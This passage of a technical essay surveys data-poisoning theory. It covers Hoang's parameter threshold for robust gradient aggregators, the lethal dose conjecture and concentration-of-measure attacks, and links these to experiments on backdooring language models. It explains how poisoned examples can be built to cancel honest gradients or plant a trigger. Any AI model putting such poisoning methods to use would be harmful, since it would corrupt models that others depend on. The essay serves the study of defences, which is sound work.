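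Some of the distance between users does grow with √d, because a user with few examples has a noisy gradient. But this noise spreads across all directions, whereas the proof puts all the disagreement along one line. In the scenario with an honest dissenter, the variance among honest users along that line is about 4 billion. If users were equally far from the centre but spread evenly over 10¹² directions, the variance in each direction would be 1. Filtering's bound would then be 0.03 with unlimited data, although it would be much larger with few users.

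El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that training can resist poisoning when most users are honest, all honest users draw from the same distribution, and each supplies enough data. Their argument therefore depends on disagreement among honest users, which they illustrate with the unfinished sentence "the greatest of all time tennis player is". Some users would complete it with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams or Rafael Nadal, and collecting more text from each wouldn't change that.

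This limit is the error floor for participants with different data, (G/2)√(f/(n − 2f)), which is exactly Δ/999 here. As in the keyboard example, the server cannot distinguish an honest minority from attackers. If it returns −Δ when the dissenter is honest, the honest users' average loss is only 0.1% higher than it could be. If 20% of users were malicious, the unavoidable error would rise to a quarter of Δ. The number of attackers therefore matters far more here than the number of parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose, as one remedy, certifying that each data provider is a real person.

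The same paper cites a theorem in which d does appear, but it concerns differential privacy, which limits how much the result can reveal about whether any one user took part. For a fixed level of privacy, the squared error of the mean must be at least of order dΔ²/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. Larger models may well be harder to protect in this sense, but hiding users' data is a different task from resisting poisoning.

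### How one poisoned example can outweigh a hundred honest ones

Hoang gives d a real role. The setting is linear or logistic regression with d parameters, H honest examples and P poisoned ones. The trainer computes a gradient for each example and combines them with the geometric median or a clipped mean. Suppose the honest inputs spread equally in all directions, there are enough of them, and

d ≥ 169 × (H/P)².

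Then for any model the attackers choose, with probability close to 1 there are P poisoned examples that make the combined gradient exactly zero at that model. If gradient descent reaches that model, training stops.

The reason is that honest gradients point in very different directions. In linear regression, an example's gradient points along its input or against it. When the dimension d is high, a random input is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction, including the direction from the attackers' model to the true one. Each honest gradient is therefore mostly perpendicular to that direction, and only a fraction of order 1/√d of its length is useful. The perpendicular parts largely cancel.

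For a model with d = 1.69 million parameters, √d is 1,300. The geometric median gives every vector a pull of strength 1, and Hoang proves that the useful part of this pull averages at most 13/1,300, or 0.01, per honest example. A hundred honest examples then have a combined useful pull of at most 1, which a single poisoned example can cancel.

An attacker can easily make such an example against the geometric median. The attacker takes an ordinary random input, which looks just like an honest one, and gives it the label that the attacker's model would predict, so the example's gradient at that model is zero. A vector that lies exactly at a point can hold the geometric median there against a pull of up to 1 from any direction.

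An attack on a clipped mean has to work differently, because a zero gradient adds nothing to that mean. The poisoned gradients must all point in the direction opposite to the sum of the clipped honest gradients. Hoang obtains them from the gradient inversion lemma, which is only partly true for logistic regression.

### What the threshold means

With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, the threshold is 169 × 100², or 1.69 million parameters, and Hoang concludes that secure training would require a linear model to have no more than about that many. But the theorem also requires the number of honest examples, H, to be at least 6,272 × d × ln d, where d is the number of parameters. At the threshold, that means about 150 billion honest examples and 1.5 billion poisoned ones.

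Both figures are much larger than the attack requires, because the proof uses generous constants. In linear regression without label noise, the useful part of an honest pull averages about 0.8/√d, not 12/√d or 13/√d. On that basis, 10,000 poisoned examples among a million honest ones would be enough to attack a model with about 6,500 parameters or more. A model with fewer than 1.7 million parameters is therefore not necessarily safe.

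Attackers need even fewer poisoned examples when the parameters far outnumber the examples. The pulls of H honest examples are then almost all at right angles to one another, so by the Pythagorean theorem their combined strength is only about √H times the strength of one. A thousand poisoned examples could therefore balance a million honest ones. Hoang notes that in this case the number of poisoned examples needed can grow more slowly than the number of honest ones.

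### Whether training reaches the attackers' model

Training does not necessarily reach every point where it would stop. Suppose the trainer uses the geometric median, and the model lies very slightly to one side of the attackers' target. The ordinary-looking poisoned examples no longer have zero gradients. They each pull towards the target with an average useful strength of 0.8/√d, no more than honest examples pull towards the true model. Since there are a hundred times as many honest examples, the model moves away from the target and towards the true model. This version of the attack would keep a model at the target only if training began exactly there.

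Attackers can fix this by designing the inputs. If every poisoned input lies along the line between the true model and the target, each poisoned example pulls towards the target with its full strength of 1, and the target then attracts the model. But the attackers need to know roughly where honest training is heading, and their inputs no longer look ordinary.

The objection doesn't apply to clipping. For a linear model, clipping each example's gradient amounts to minimising a convex loss that grows more slowly for large errors. Any point where the combined gradient is zero is a minimum of that loss, so gradient descent with small enough steps leads to a minimum.

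Participants who can forge gradients can attack the geometric median more easily by sending zeros at every step. If P of them do this, the median is zero whenever the honest gradients, each scaled to unit length, sum to a vector of length at most P. If that condition holds from the first step, training never leaves its starting point.

### Strong aggregators and uneven spread

Filtering is designed to detect poisoned gradients that all point the same way. In linear regression without label noise, if the attackers' model lies at distance 1 from the true one, the honest mean gradient there has length 1 and the honest variance is at most 2 in any direction. To cancel that mean gradient under plain averaging, 1% of the examples would need gradients of length about 100. These would add about 100 to the variance along their direction, so the filter would detect them.

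Ignoring constants, the bound on filtering's bias is √2 × √0.01, or 0.14, well below the gradient's length of 1. The spread of the honest gradients shrinks as the model approaches the true one, so the bias stays small relative to the gradient throughout training. For 1.69 million parameters, this guarantee needs on the order of d/ε² = 17 billion examples, and Hoang's theorem assumes nine times as many, about 150 billion. Hoang leaves open whether the result extends to all robust aggregators. This calculation indicates that it does not extend to filtering in the regime the theorem covers, although filtering that many gradients would take a huge amount of computation.

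Making a model larger weakens the guarantee if the number of examples stays fixed. With a billion parameters and a million examples, chance alone raises the largest directional variance in the sample to about 1,060. The bound at 1% corruption is then 3.3, more than three times the length of the gradient.

Real data also varies much more in some directions than in others. Measurements on small image networks suggest an effective dimension of between 3 and about 40. At 40, an honest gradient in a linear model pulls with an average strength of about 0.8/√40 = 0.13 along the most variable direction. A hundred honest examples together pull with a strength of 13, so one poisoned example cannot cancel them. Attackers can still control the model in directions where honest inputs hardly vary. Changes there have little effect on ordinary predictions, but they could make the model respond to a trigger,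 as with the nonsense word in the spam filter.

The attack on clipping also assumes that attackers can choose any input. Hoang expects limits on the size of inputs, such as a range of pixel values, to make little difference, because the attack depends mainly on direction. But deep networks also restrict the directions available to attackers. In a network that sorts images into ten classes, a given image can produce only ten different gradients, one for each label. Hoang argues informally that this multiplies the threshold by the number of classes, and expects the threshold to be even higher in practice because the gradients of networks are not spread equally.

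### Training fewer parameters

If extra dimensions help attackers, a trainer could use fewer. Hoang tested this defence on synthetic data with 5,000 honest examples. The true model's weights were 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and the trainer used only the first d inputs. Attackers sent very long gradients that pushed the model directly away from the true weights.

The error first fell as d grew, because the model had more information. It then rose until the model was worse than one with all its weights at zero. In linear regression with the trimmed mean, two forged gradients among 5,002 did serious damage. The coordinate-wise median held up better, but it was still badly harmed when forgeries made up less than 1% of the gradients. The best value of d was lower when there were more forgeries.

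These experiments don't test the theorem directly, since they use neither the geometric median nor clipping. They also leave it unclear whether size itself causes the harm. Hoang kept the number of examples at 5,000 while raising d to as much as 5,000, so the number of examples per parameter fell. With random inputs, the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction is about (1 − √(d/5,000))². This is 0.47 when d is 500 and 0.011 when d is 4,000, so by the b/m rule for bowl-shaped losses, the same bias can move the larger model about 40 times as far. More examples would remove much of this effect.

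Hoang found the same pattern on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed. The first layer multiplies each image's pixels by d random vectors and applies a sigmoid to the results, and the second is a linear classifier trained on them. With the trimmed mean and at most 1% of gradients forged, the loss on held-out images fell and then rose as d increased, and the largest models did very badly.

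In the synthetic test, the inputs were already in order of importance, so the trainer knew which to keep. A real trainer would have to work out which inputs matter from data that attackers may have tampered with. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that smaller models would be more secure, but expect them to be significantly less accurate.

Another option is to group examples by source and send the aggregator one gradient per source. Averaging many honest examples gives a gradient with a larger useful part. Hoang conjectures that if every honest source has 1,000 examples, the threshold rises about a thousandfold, with H and P now counting sources. This is unproven and assumes that honest sources agree on how to label their data.

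### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient method needs k clean examples to predict a given input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/k poisoned examples in a training set of N. They assume that attackers know the distribution of clean data and can both add and remove examples.

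Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for the case of learning unrelated facts. Suppose a training set of 100,000 examples covers 1,000 facts, each of which appears about 100 times, and no fact helps to predict another. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular fact. An attacker can control the answer about that fact by changing its 100 examples, which is N/k. Wang and colleagues also proved the conjecture for classes that form perfectly separate clusters and for classes with Gaussian distributions.

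The number of parameters does not appear in the conjecture. The dose depends on how much data the task needs, so a larger model that learns from fewer examples could be easier to protect.

If the conjecture is true, the voting method of Deep Partition Aggregation is optimal up to a constant factor. Suppose 500 examples are enough to train a fairly good classifier. A set of 50,000 is then enough to train 100 classifiers, and a vote of 80 to 20 for the right answer withstands 29 poisoned examples, compared with a conjectured limit of order 100.

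A better learner should therefore give a better defence. Wang and colleagues tested this by training each classifier on automatically altered copies of its images as well as the originals. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers then matched their previous accuracy with half as much data. This let the trainer split the data into more parts, which roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples that the vote could provably withstand at similar accuracy. On German traffic signs, that number more than tripled.

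The conjecture concerns one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may overestimate the effect of attacks on overall accuracy, because one set of poisoned examples may not affect many inputs at once. In the example with 1,000 facts, changing 100 labels corrupts one fact and leaves the other 999 intact.

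### Replacing a few examples with correct ones

High dimensions help attackers in another way if the dimension is the number of training examples. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider any deterministic learning method, with or without a defence. Suppose that it misclassifies a certain input for a share p of all possible training sets of N examples. An attacker can make it fail on that input with probability 1 − q by replacing at most

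√(N × ln(1/(pq)))

examples, and every replacement has a correct label. For a million examples and p = q = 1%, this is about 3,000, or 0.3% of the data. With 100 times as many examples the number rises tenfold, so the share falls to 0.03%.

Coin tosses show why so few changes are enough. In a million tosses, there is a 1% chance of getting more than about 501,160 heads. But 99% of the time there are at least 498,840, so changing about 2,300 tosses turns almost any sequence into one of the rare ones. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. When a point consists of many independent choices, nearly all points lie close to any set that isn't extremely small. The same holds when each point is a training set, if the distance between two training sets is the number of examples in which they differ.

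The theorem covers every aggregator, including strong ones, but the attacker has to know the entire training set before changing it. The theorem also shows only that suitable replacements exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) constructs attacks that run in polynomial time.

The failure must also be one that honest data could have caused by bad luck. If a model misclassifies an input for only one in 10¹² honest training sets, the attack needs only about 5,700 replacements out of a million. But the attack does not help to plant a backdoor whose trigger never appears in honest data, because honest data has no chance of causing that failure. Since the bound depends on N and not on d, it gives no reason to expect a larger model to be more vulnerable than a smaller one trained on the same data.

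### Comparing models of different sizes

Language models usually train on more data as they grow. If the number of honest examples is proportional to d, Hoang's threshold implies that the share of poisoned examples an attack needs falls as 1/√d, while the number it needs rises as √d. That number would rise almost fivefold between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but it did not rise noticeably in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because Hoang's attackers control the whole model, while a backdoor only has to add a response to a trigger.

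Isolating the effect of size requires varying the number of parameters while keeping the data the same. Souly and colleagues came close to this with a model of 600 million parameters trained on about 24 billion tokens and one of 2 billion trained on about 20 billion. The same 250 documents were enough to poison both. But the larger model was only about three times the size of the smaller one, and neither was trained with a robust aggregator. A direct test of Hoang's prediction would be to train networks of several sizes on the same data, with the geometric median and with a filter, and measure how many poisoned examples it takes to ruin each one.
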